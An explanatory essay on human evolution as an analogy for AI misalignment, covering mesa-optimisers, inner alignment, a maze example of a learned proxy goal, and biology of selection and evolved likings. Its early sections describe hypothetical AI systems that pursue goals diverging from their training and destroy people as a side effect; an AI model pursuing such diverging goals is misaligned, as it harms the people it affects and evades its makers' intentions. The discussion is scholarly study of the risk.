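# Human evolution as an example of misaligned optimisation

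## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, often use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured human motives that helped spread genes. Yet people want food, comfort, status and love for their own sake, and few think about spreading their genes. In pursuing these things, people have also wiped out many other species, mostly without meaning to. These writers worry that training could similarly produce an AI system whose goals differ from what the training rewarded, and that the system could harm people by pursuing those goals.

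The taste for rich food shows how an evolved preference can lead to extinctions. Fat and sugar were scarce for most of human prehistory. People who liked them ate more of them, survived lean seasons more often and left more children, who inherited the liking. Large animals carry a lot of meat and fat, so people hunted them, in some places until none remained. In New Zealand the moa, flightless birds of which the largest weighed over 200 kilograms, disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival. The settlers hunted moa for food, and there is no reason to think that any of them wanted the birds to die out.

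### Selection, drives and optimisers

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. The fitness of a trait is the average number of surviving offspring that its carriers leave. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose one person in a hundred carries a gene for a stronger taste for fat, and carriers leave 2.1 surviving children on average while everyone else leaves 2.0. In the simplest model, in which children always inherit their parent's version of the gene, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 percent a generation. After about 190 generations, or a little under 5,000 years, ninety-nine people in a hundred carry it. This process involves no foresight, and whether it makes sense to say it has a goal is disputed. Inclusive fitness also counts a trait's effect on the reproduction of relatives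 who share it. This effect is how a habit of feeding one's sister's children can spread even if it leaves people with somewhat fewer children of their own.

According to a Macmillan biology textbook, selection can shape an animal's feeding behaviour as well as its body, because what the animal chooses to eat affects how many offspring it can produce.

Some of the resulting behaviour is more or less mechanical, like a plant's growth toward light. Some comes from drives, which are evolved motives, such as hunger or the wish for status, that an animal acts on for their own sake. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a hungry person who opens a fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution gave the person hunger, and the person worked out how to satisfy it. Satisfying hunger is a proxy for fitness, meaning something the animal pursues in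 place of fitness itself because the two usually go together. When surroundings change and a drive that used to serve reproduction no longer does, biologists call this a mismatch.

AI researchers describe the same arrangement as one optimiser producing another. An outer optimiser is a process that selects or trains a system. If the resulting system itself searches for ways to reach goals, it is an inner optimiser. In the human case, natural selection is the outer optimiser and the brain is the inner one. For AI, the outer optimiser is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce a measured error. The resulting network may or may not be an inner optimiser.

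The answer to that last question depends on what happens inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the pair the "base optimizer" and the "mesa-optimizer" (*mesa* being Greek for below). It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. By this definition most organisms, such as plants, are closer to the bottle cap than to the designer, because they run on heuristics that selection has already sifted. Humans do search, which is why they can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers.

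A system is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from some standard, and the standard has to be named. People are misaligned with inclusive fitness, which is no criticism of them. An AI can be misaligned with at least two standards: the criterion used to train it, and what its makers intended when they chose that criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching a system's own objective to the training criterion "inner alignment", and the problem of matching the criterion to the makers' intentions "outer alignment". Human evolution can illustrate only inner alignment, because natural selection had no maker whose intentions the criterion might have failed to capture.

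### Two comparisons

The moa story contains two separate comparisons with AI, which writers often treat as one. The first, based on how evolution shaped humans, is about the goals a system ends up with. The second, based on how humans affected other species, is about what happens to others when the system achieves its goals.

The evolution-to-human comparison goes as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains by one criterion, inclusive fitness.
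2. Human brains are inner optimisers: they search for ways to reach goals.
3. Those goals are drives, which served as proxies for inclusive fitness in ancestral surroundings. Hardly anyone pursues inclusive fitness itself.
4. In new surroundings and with new technology, people satisfy their drives in ways that add nothing to their inclusive fitness or reduce it.
5. Training an AI by gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
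6. Therefore a capable AI may come to pursue goals that differ from the criterion of its training, and the difference may show only when its surroundings or its powers change.

The human-to-species comparison has a different starting point:

1. People became far better than any other animal at reshaping the world to suit themselves.
2. They used this ability to satisfy their own drives.
3. The survival of other species counted for little or nothing in what they were trying to do.
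4. Many species died out as a side effect, that is, as a result of pursuing a goal that was no part of the goal.
5. A sufficiently powerful AI would stand to people roughly as people have stood to other species, both in ability and in how little the weaker party's survival counts among its goals.
6. Therefore such an AI may destroy people as a side effect of getting what it wants.

CASSE's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* illustrates the scale of the first premise by putting humans and their livestock at 95 percent of the mass of all mammals on Earth, which it credits largely to human intelligence. CASSE is a group that campaigns for an economy without growth.

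One can accept either comparison and reject the other. The moa hunters were not misaligned with fitness in any obvious way, because the meat fed their children and their taste for it still had the effect that had made it spread, but the moa died out anyway. An AI that pursued its training criterion exactly could likewise do a lot of damage if nothing in the criterion protected people. Conversely, a couple who use contraception and never have children are misaligned with inclusive fitness, but their choice harms no species.

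The two comparisons are connected through the fifth premise of the human-to-species comparison, that human survival would count for little among an AI's goals. People usually support this premise with the conclusion of the evolution-to-human comparison, that an AI's goals would differ from its training criterion. That conclusion is much weaker than the premise, because the difference could be small or could harm nobody. Supporting the premise takes a further argument about how large the difference is likely to be.

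In both comparisons, the first four premises are about the past, and evidence from biology and history can settle them, at least in principle. Only the fifth is about AI. Critics have mostly attacked the fifth premise of the evolution-to-human comparison. For example, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection acts only on the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly.

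### How the argument developed

The difference between what people want and what would spread their genes was a theme in popular biology before anyone connected it with AI. Richard Dawkins ended the 1976 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, which explains evolution as competition among genes, by claiming that humans alone on Earth can rebel against their genes. In a note to the 1989 edition he gave contraception as an everyday example. Dawkins welcomed this ability because it meant that people need not do what would best spread their genes. The later argument about AI concerns the same fact, but from the standpoint of evolution, the process that shaped people.

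John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the idea its technical form in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that selection has built, and to execute one is to run it, whether or not it helps in the case at hand. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they argue that selection cannot fit behaviour to an individual's particular situation because it has no access to that situation.

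Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, built a short essay around their sentence, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). The essay is about people and does not discuss AI. Yudkowsky asks what a taste bud is and separates the answers that people usually lump together as its "purpose". The cause of a taste bud is many generations of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and reproduced. The taste bud itself is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that make its owner want more of the same food. Its consequence today may be a craving for chocolate, weight gain and fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that produced it. Yudkowsky adds that nobody who set out to maximise inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

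He also rejects the idea that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band. People don't work out what would have suited their ancestors, and many modern activities, such as eating chocolate, had no ancestral counterpart.

By the late 2010s, people who discussed AI risk called inner optimisers "optimization daemons", a term that came out of conversations about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it, partly because that origin made it sound too human, but they still used evolution to introduce their own terms. In their account, natural selection picks organisms, to a first approximation, by inclusive genetic fitness, but it produced brains that optimise for something else. When those brains do something new, such as deciding not to have children, they can score very badly on fitness.

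They also explained how the same thing could happen in a neural network. Suppose an agent learning to get through mazes receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn identical rewards, so training cannot distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will head for the red objects, navigating as competently as before. Redness is the proxy, and the red objects that are not doors correspond to cheap sugar in the human case. The example does not rely on biology, but it is a thought experiment and leaves open how often real training goes this way.

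In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as evocative and, to some extent, as an existence proof. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an essay on the argument, states the stronger reading that in the one known instance of a process creating general intelligence, the creature's target did not match the creator's, so alignment does not happen by default. A single instance can serve as an existence proof because it refutes the claim that the targets must match, but it provides little evidence about how often they fail to.

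Human evolution is a central example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. The fourth chapter imagines aliens who study early humans and try to guess what their descendants will eat once they can make any food they like. The aliens know that humans like the taste of fat, sugar and salt. A sensible guess would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but supermarkets sell ice cream instead. The other example is sucralose, a sweetener that people seek out although it supplies almost no energy.

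These two foods support different claims. Ice cream is still full of calories, so the aliens had the general direction right, and the example mainly shows that the particulars are hard to foresee. *And it was surprisingly good* offers some evidence against even that. In it, a blogger describes serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt to about ten people. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equal. The group was tiny and self-selected, and the blogger grants that what people mass-produce is a separate matter from what they would enjoy if someone handed it to them. Sucralose is more troubling for anyone hoping to rely on general directions, because it tastes sweet without supplying the calories that made a taste for sweetness useful.

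The book also draws a stronger conclusion than its predecessors did. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained system's goals might differ from its training criterion. Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Hanson (2025) quotes this passage to dispute it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*.

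On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that plenty of people do want children. *A lot of people want kids* describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and lengthens healthy life. They expect that most parents would eventually choose it, which would mean that parents love their children and not their genes. That is a guess, though a believable one. They then argue that an AI that cared about friendliness only as people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, extends the argument to the fate of the human species. In its scenario, the AI steers toward something that looks pointless to people, and "our extinction would be a side effect".

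The example has since reached classrooms well outside the field. In November 2026 Masanori Hanada, a physicist at Queen Mary University of London, released *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes for undergraduates. Hanada claims no originality for them and aims to explain the standard material plainly. After introducing the mesa-optimiser, Hanada (2026) gives humans as "a famous example", explaining that evolution optimised them for leaving offspring, but they act on pleasure, love and curiosity, use contraception and grow overweight on sweet food. The passage is a few lines long and omits the caution in the 2019 footnote.

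## What natural selection selects for

The evolution-to-human comparison assumes that natural selection shaped human brains by one criterion, inclusive fitness. Biologists understand well how selection changes a population, and the calculation is short. It is harder to say whether selection maximises fitness, or anything else, and the assumption depends on the answer.

### How a trait spreads

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, applies numbers from a textbook to moths. Slightly simplified, the example starts with two kinds of moth, ten of each, that do not interbreed. Of the plain moths' offspring, 1 percent survive to adulthood, and each survivor has 300 offspring, so the plain moths' fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. The other kind has better camouflage, which raises survival to 1.33 percent and fitness to 4. After one generation there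 are 30 plain moths and 40 camouflaged ones, so the camouflaged share has risen from 50 to 57 percent. Each generation multiplies the ratio of camouflaged to plain moths by 4/3, so after seven generations it is (4/3)^7, or about 7.5 to 1, and camouflaged moths make up about 88 percent of the population.

The two fitnesses affect the variants' shares of the population only through their ratio. A run of bad years that halved both, to 1.5 and 2, would slow the population's growth but leave each generation's shares the same. Biologists therefore often use relative fitness, a variant's fitness divided by the population's average. At the start the average is 3.5, so the relative fitnesses are 0.86 and 1.14.

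The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, covers any trait that varies. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives its simplest form:

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

The left side is the change in the trait's average value over one generation. The covariance on the right measures how much the trait and relative fitness vary together. It is positive if animals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring than average. It is zero if the trait makes no difference to the number of offspring, or if all the animals are alike, because then there are no differences to select between. In the moth example, each camouflaged moth scores 1 and each plain moth scores 0. The average score is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.071, so the next generation's average is 0.571, which is the 57 percent found above.

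This form assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average. The full equation adds a second term for the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives both terms and attributes the second to mutation. Better nutrition can also contribute to the second term, by making children taller than their parents without any change in their genes.

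Poor resemblance between parent and offspring also explains why a lot of competition never builds anything complicated. Companies compete and fail, but a spin-off may have little in common with the firm it came from, so any advantage the parent had is lost within a few generations. In DNA, only about one letter in a hundred million changes between parent and offspring, so small advantages can accumulate for as long as they remain advantages.

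### When average fitness rises and when it falls

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The covariance is then the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which is how much average fitness rises in a generation. In the moth example the variance is 0.25 and the average is 3.5, so the average rises by 0.071. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls, and it keeps rising until only the fittest variant is left. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a founder of mathematical genetics, called a version of this result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It is the nearest thing in biology to a proof that evolution maximises fitness.

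The proof assumes that each variant's fitness stays constant and that offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. Mutation breaks the second assumption, because most mutations are harmful. Harris describes a population whose members are very fit but whose slightly altered offspring are not. Such a population can lose out to one whose fittest members are less fit but which tolerates mutation better, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can also lower average fitness, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* points out.

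The first condition fails whenever the value of a trait depends on how many others have it. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) splits the change in average fitness into two parts. The first is the genetic variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem. The second is the average change in the variants' fitness as the mix of variants shifts. Average fitness falls when the second part is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

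A made-up example illustrates the model. Suppose the ordinary variant always has fitness 3. A new variant has fitness 4 when it is very rare, but loses 0.02 for every percentage point of the population it makes up. It spreads while its fitness is above 3, so it stops at 50 percent. Average fitness starts at 3 and rises to 3.125 when the new variant makes up a quarter of the population. It then declines, even though selection still favours the new variant, and is back at 3 by the time the variant stops spreading.

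Natural selection can also leave a population worse off. Suppose some shrubs evolve trunks. While trunks are rare, they help the plants that have them, because a taller plant takes light from its neighbours, which weaken and die. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and the energy that used to go into fruit still goes into wood. The trees now leave fewer offspring than the shrubs did, but a tree that went back to being a shrub would be shaded by the others and leave even fewer.

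Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defends Fisher's theorem against cases like this. On Gardner's reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection, and Fisher attributed the rest to a deteriorating environment, which for a tree includes the other trees. Gardner gives the example of selfishness. Each animal does better by being more selfish than its companions, so selfishness spreads until every animal has more selfish companions and fewer offspring. The direct effect of selection on average fitness is positive throughout, but average fitness still falls. The theorem holds on this reading, but it no longer predicts whether a population will do better or worse. Gardner thinks this matters little, since the theorem still predicts which way the trait will evolve.

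Some populations have no fixed order of better and worse traits. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) gives the example of the side-blotched lizard, whose males have three ways of getting mates. Territory holders gain on mate guarders where guarding is common, guarders gain on sneakers where sneaking is common, and sneakers gain on territory holders where territories are common. If selection always increased some quantity, each type would need a higher value than the type it gains on, which is impossible in a cycle. Dieckmann and Ferrière argue that realistic models usually have no such quantity.

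### Selection and the survival of a species

The Price equation has no term for a species' population size or its chances of survival. One result is the number of males. *Evolving to Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares two groups in which every mother has four children. Mothers in the first group have two daughters and two sons, while those in the second have three daughters and one son. As long as a few males can father everyone's young, the second group will have 50 percent more grandchildren and 125 percent more great-grandchildren. Yet most animals produce about as many sons as daughters, even where fathers do nothing for their young. When males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons get more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until this advantage disappears.

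Some genes spread by distorting inheritance. Yudkowsky describes a Y chromosome whose carriers father only sons. A carrier passes it to all his offspring instead of the usual half, so it leaves twice as many copies as an ordinary Y. If one male in a thousand carries it at first and carriers mate as often as other males, about half the males carry it after ten generations. After twenty, fewer than one birth in two thousand is female. The chromosome still has the same advantage over the ordinary Y, even though the population is about to die out.

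Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that makes its carrier die to save everyone from extinction. By the same accounting, this gene would become rarer even if the species would need it again. The rescue helps carriers and non-carriers equally, so it adds nothing to the covariance, while the carrier's death lowers it.

Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for cases in which selection drives a population to extinction. In one model that Dieckmann and Ferrière describe, larger animals win contests with smaller ones, but beyond a certain size they have fewer young. The animals also breed less well when they are thinly spread, for instance because mates are hard to find. If size matters enough in contests, selection favours larger bodies at every step. Past a critical size, births can no longer keep up with deaths at any population density, and the population drops to zero. In milder models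 it shrinks gradually, or falls suddenly to a low level where chance events can wipe it out.

Most of this evidence is theoretical. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real populations. The clearest cases come from the laboratory. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather, and a small minority become spores that can survive starvation. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that in repeated experiments such cheaters spread quickly, and that some of the populations crashed or died out. For wild species there are only candidates. *Approaches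 to Macroevolution* lists traits that may help individuals while making extinction more likely, such as large body size in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants.

A ruinous gene can be kept in check when groups that carry it die out and leave room for groups that don't. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be what keeps the distorting chromosome rare. This safeguard works only where groups are fairly separate, and only after some of them have died out, so a species that forms a single breeding population lacks it. A drive could also spread among humans because it helped some people leave more children than others, regardless of its later effects on the species or its neighbours. People may consider extinction a disaster, but it is not a failure of natural selection, which does not aim to preserve species.

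### Whether fitness is the target

Sotala goes further and argues that selection targets traits and was never aimed at fitness. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection is favouring a trait. In Sotala's example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and for simplicity a single gene controls their colour. 36 moths are pale, with two copies of the light version of the gene, 48 are intermediate, with one copy of each version, and 16 are dark, with two copies of the dark version. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If every breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, the 120 copies of the light version become 5,400 and the 80 copies of the dark version become 2,600. Fitness, measured as copies passed on per original copy, is therefore 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the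 dark version, and the light version's share rises from 60 to 67.5 percent.

Average fitness will rise as the light version spreads. But it would be odd to say the breeder is optimising the moths for fitness, because the breeder wants pale moths and may never have thought about fitness. Whatever trait the breeder preferred would have had the highest fitness. Sotala adds that the equations are the same if birds do the choosing.

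In the wild, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Factory soot made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common in English industrial cities, and pale ones returned when the air got cleaner. Some bacterial populations change in a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills off its rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it, and then removes the antidote for the same reason. A strain that makes both can then take over again. Sotala concludes that humans were never selected for a single thing called fitness, only for many particular things, such as caring for their children, and that people still largely want those things. An AI trained on one unchanging criterion should then be more likely to keep to it than the usual argument suggests. Sotala also disputes that contraception marked a break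 with the past, arguing that people have always limited family size.

In a comment under the post, one reader accepted most of the biology but not the conclusion, arguing that a shifting criterion is normal in reinforcement learning, where an AI system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The commenter gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic that beats weak early versions earns rewards only until later versions learn to counter it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria's situation is like rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins regularly and then rewarding it for losing.

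That reply seems to confuse a tactic with the result. Making toxin corresponds to a tactic, and leaving more descendants than rival bacteria corresponds to winning. Selection favours leaving more descendants at every stage of the cycle. Sotala anticipates this answer and points to another difference, that AlphaGo's training pushed it consistently towards one goal, while evolution gave people an assortment of motives, some only loosely connected with having children. This is true, but it is a difference in what selection produced and doesn't show that selection had no constant criterion.

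The commenter also responds to the breeder example by pointing out that the breeder chooses a colour first and arranges the moths' circumstances to suit it, whereas in nature the circumstances determine which colour is favoured. If someone blackened every tree trunk, birds would start to eat fewer dark moths, but the breeder would go on picking pale ones. Natural selection does have one constant criterion, reproducing more than whatever rivals are around, but the traits that satisfy it can reverse from one century to the next.

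Later in the exchange, Sotala accepted a weaker version of the argument about AI and rejected a stronger one. The weaker version is that a drive, once formed, keeps operating even when its effects on fitness have changed, so a trained system may not keep doing what its trainers wanted in new conditions. The stronger version is that human history gives good reason to expect a trained system to depart from its training almost beyond recognition. The commenter thought the case for worry had only ever needed the weaker version.

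### Traits and molecules

The word "gene" can mean a unit of inheritance or a stretch of DNA. Selection makes genes more common in the first sense. Gregor Mendel identified these units by their effects on pea plants, without knowing what they were made of. More copies of the DNA molecule don't in themselves add to fitness. If they did, an animal could easily multiply its fitness by packing ten copies of its genome into every cell. Animals don't generally do this, and human red blood cells even eject their nucleus, with the DNA in it, as they mature. Copies in a cell that leaves no descendants make no difference to the next generation.

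Transposons are borderline cases. They are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the same genome. Yudkowsky mentions one, 300 letters long, that occurs up to a million times in human DNA. Transposons do spread as molecules, often with some harm to the animal, but they too depend on offspring to carry them.

This distinction weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that parents who would let doctors replace their child's DNA must love the child and not the genes. If the replacement passes on the family's traits to grandchildren as reliably as DNA did, the parents lose nothing that selection favours by giving up the DNA. The example would test whether parents care about genes in the sense that matters for evolution only if the treatment stopped the child from passing on any inherited traits.

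### Fitness as a utility function

Selection acts on a variant's present effects, so a variant that lowers fitness now will usually disappear even if it would greatly raise fitness in a hundred generations. This makes fitness different from a utility function in decision theory, although people sometimes call it the utility function of evolution. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent with that function chooses the available option with the highest expected number. Selection doesn't compare future outcomes like this, and, as the trees show, it doesn't reliably raise a population's average fitness either.

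The phrase makes better sense when applied to organisms. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call it "an incredibly useful approximation" that selection makes organisms look as if they were designed to maximise their inclusive fitness. They argue that selection can maximise a quantity in this sense only if the organism has control over it and selection favours genes that increase it. The average fitness of a population meets neither condition, and nor does the survival of a species. Inclusive fitness meets both in a wide range of cases, though not in every mathematical model. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody has established the principle in full generality, but defend it because biologists who study social behaviour could hardly work without it.

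Used this way, the utility function is a tool for prediction and implies nothing about what an animal wants. A botanist can estimate how tall a tree will grow by working out which height would leave it the most descendants, given the trees around it. An estimate based on the best height for the forest would be much too low.

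## Why selection produced drives and not a desire for fitness

Natural selection produced separate drives for food, sex and much else, rather than a single desire to leave as many surviving offspring as possible. Someone with that single desire would not need hunger, because they would eat in order to stay alive and have children.

A few economists have suggested, roughly, that selection didn't produce a desire for offspring because such a desire helps only someone who knows what leads to offspring, and human ancestors mostly didn't know. A liking for fat helped even without that knowledge.

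### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that a single life is too small a sample for an individual to learn what leads to offspring by trying things and counting the results. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, an average of 5/3. Option B reverses the probabilities and averages 4/3. An individual who cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and picks at random after a tie. A does better in the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A only two times in three.

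An individual who inherits a liking for A chooses it every time. Leaving aside the trials, experimenters average about 1.56 offspring and individuals with the liking average 1.67, so the ratio of individuals with the liking to experimenters grows by 7 percent a generation. More trials don't help much. Trying each option three times raises the chance of settling on A to 79 percent, but it uses up six attempts at breeding, and few animals that reproduce as slowly as humans get many more than that.

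Real choices are much harder to learn from than this. Someone who eats three meals a day for forty years eats more than 40,000 meals, and the number of their surviving children can't show which meals helped. The gene for a taste for fat in the earlier example raised the average from 2.0 surviving children to 2.1, a difference no parent could have noticed. Natural selection also gets only one result from each life, but it adds up the results of a whole population over many generations. As Robson puts it, a built-in liking replaces the experience of one individual with that of a large number. The liking also takes effect at every meal, long before the number of grandchildren is known.

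Robson compares this to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the resulting position, partly by counting the pieces each side has left. The score for each piece could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. If the program scored only checkmate, it would have no basis for choosing among most moves. A liking for food corresponds to the score for a rook, which matters only because players with an extra rook tend to win.

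Likings also require less inherited information than built-in choices. With 100 kinds of food there are 4,950 possible pairs, and an animal could in principle inherit the right choice for each. Inheriting a value for each food takes only 100 numbers and some way of comparing them. Values also let the animal learn. In a foraging model that Robson and Robalino describe, an individual decides which foods to look for and where. Each food's contribution to reproduction stays the same for a very long time, but the best places to find it change too quickly for selection to keep up. The individual does best by inheriting values for the foods and learning where to find them. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that suitable built-in values, combined with a simple rule of thumb, let individuals adapt quickly to gambles whose odds they don't know.

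### When a liking corrects a judgement

People can learn by reasoning as well as by counting results. They can work out that food keeps them alive and that staying alive lets them have more children. Someone who reasoned well enough would seem not to need a liking for food. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, built a model to find out when such likings are unnecessary.

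In the model, an individual either takes or refuses an option, such as a piece of meat with a rival standing nearby. It succeeds with probability *p* if it takes the option and *q* if it refuses, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The individual knows neither probability, but it gets a noisy signal of each, such as how strong the rival looks or how scarce food has been lately. It must use the same rule to turn each signal into an estimate. This restriction is crucial because one signal may be more reliable than the other, and a perfect reasoner would then treat them differently.

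Success is worth 1 to the individual and failure is worth 0. Taking the option is worth an additional *y*, which is the built-in liking. The individual takes the option when

*y* + (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) > 0

Individuals with different values of *y* compete, and the value that leads to the most successes takes over the population.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that if individuals interpret their signals correctly, the best *y* is zero. An individual that values only success then makes the best choices that its information allows. Strictly, its estimates need to be right only on average, and only in the cases where it judges the two options equally good, because only then would a slight liking change its decision.

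The second result covers individuals that misread their signals. For them, some nonzero *y* generally does better, except where the gains from a small liking happen to cancel the losses exactly. The best *y* satisfies the condition

average of (*p* − *q*), given that estimated *p* − estimated *q* = −*y*, is 0

The liking should leave the individual undecided when the two options really are equally good on average. A negative *y* is a built-in dislike.

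Suppose, using invented numbers, that eating gives a 0.90 chance of success and going without gives 0.80. An individual that has lived through several good years underestimates the risk of famine and puts the second figure at 0.92. Its estimated advantage from eating is then 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02. With *y* = 0, it refuses the food and lowers its chance of success by 0.10. With *y* = 0.05, the total is 0.03, so it eats.

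Now suppose that food becomes plentiful and the chance of success without this meal really is 0.92. The individual judges this correctly, but its liking for food is unchanged and the total is still 0.03, so it eats anyway and lowers its chance of success by 0.02.

The individual can't tell the two situations apart, because its estimates are identical in both. If a fraction *f* of such situations are the dangerous kind, the liking gains 0.10*f* and loses 0.02(1 − *f*) on average. The gain exceeds the loss when *f* is more than one sixth. Selection could therefore favour a liking that leads to the wrong choice most of the time, if its mistakes do much less harm than the mistakes it prevents.

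Samuelson and Swinkels give an example with a wider range of situations. The chance of success after taking the option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual sees it exactly. The chance after refusing is always 1/3, but the individual's signal of it is pure noise, equally likely to indicate anything from 0 to 1. The best strength of liking for the option is 1/3. An individual succeeds 50 percent of the time with no liking and 52.5 percent with the best liking. One that knew both chances would succeed 55.6 percent of the time, so the liking closes a little under half of the gap. It can't do more because it adds the same amount to the option's appeal in every case, whether or not the individual has made a mistake.

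A better rule for reading the signals wouldn't solve the problem if the same rule had to be used in every situation. Samuelson and Swinkels consider many situations of this type, each with its own fixed chance of success after refusing. For any given rule, *y* = 0 is best for only one value of that chance.

### Likings make up for errors

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the best strength of liking for an action depends on how far the individual misjudges the action's value, not on the value itself. They point out that people who enjoy sex, and who know that courtship leads to it, don't need a separate liking for courtship. Even a vital activity could need no built-in liking if everyone understood why it was vital.

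Only errors in close decisions affect how strong a liking should be. Suppose an option's true advantage is, on average, 0.05 plus half the individual's estimate. An individual that estimates 0.40 overrates the option, because the true advantage averages 0.25. But if its estimate is between −0.10 and 0, it refuses an option that is worth taking on average. The best liking therefore adds 0.10 to the estimate, even though the individual overrates the option most of the time. If its judgement were nearly worthless, so that the true advantage averaged 0.05 plus a twentieth of the estimate, the best liking would be 1, enough to override any judgement. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an actual case. It is partly voluntary, but nobody can put it off for long, and people seldom have good evidence that they should.

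Samuelson and Swinkels also use the idea to explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms, though both can kill and both can be good to eat. Suppose that each walk through a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but someone who wrongly believes it safe will almost certainly survive the first meal and never eat it again. The same mistake about the swamp brings no warning, and after a thousand crossings the walker has a 63 percent chance of being dead. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against the snake. Samuelson and Swinkels explain temptation in the same way, including why a steak within reach is more tempting than one in the freezer.

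The explanation is ingenious but hard to check. The best liking depends on the mistakes people made in close decisions in the distant past, and nobody can measure those mistakes now. With enough freedom to guess at them, one could justify almost any liking or fear. Robson acknowledges the general danger of "just-so stories", explanations made up to fit one fact at a time, and hopes to avoid it with models that are general and complete.

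### What a genome can specify

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likings are much easier to evolve than the knowledge that would leave people with no errors to correct. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever group does better, however complicated the chemistry. An innate understanding of vitamin A, what it does in the body and how this affects reproduction would require a great many coordinated changes to the brain. They compare nutrition with grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge. A basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, but a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

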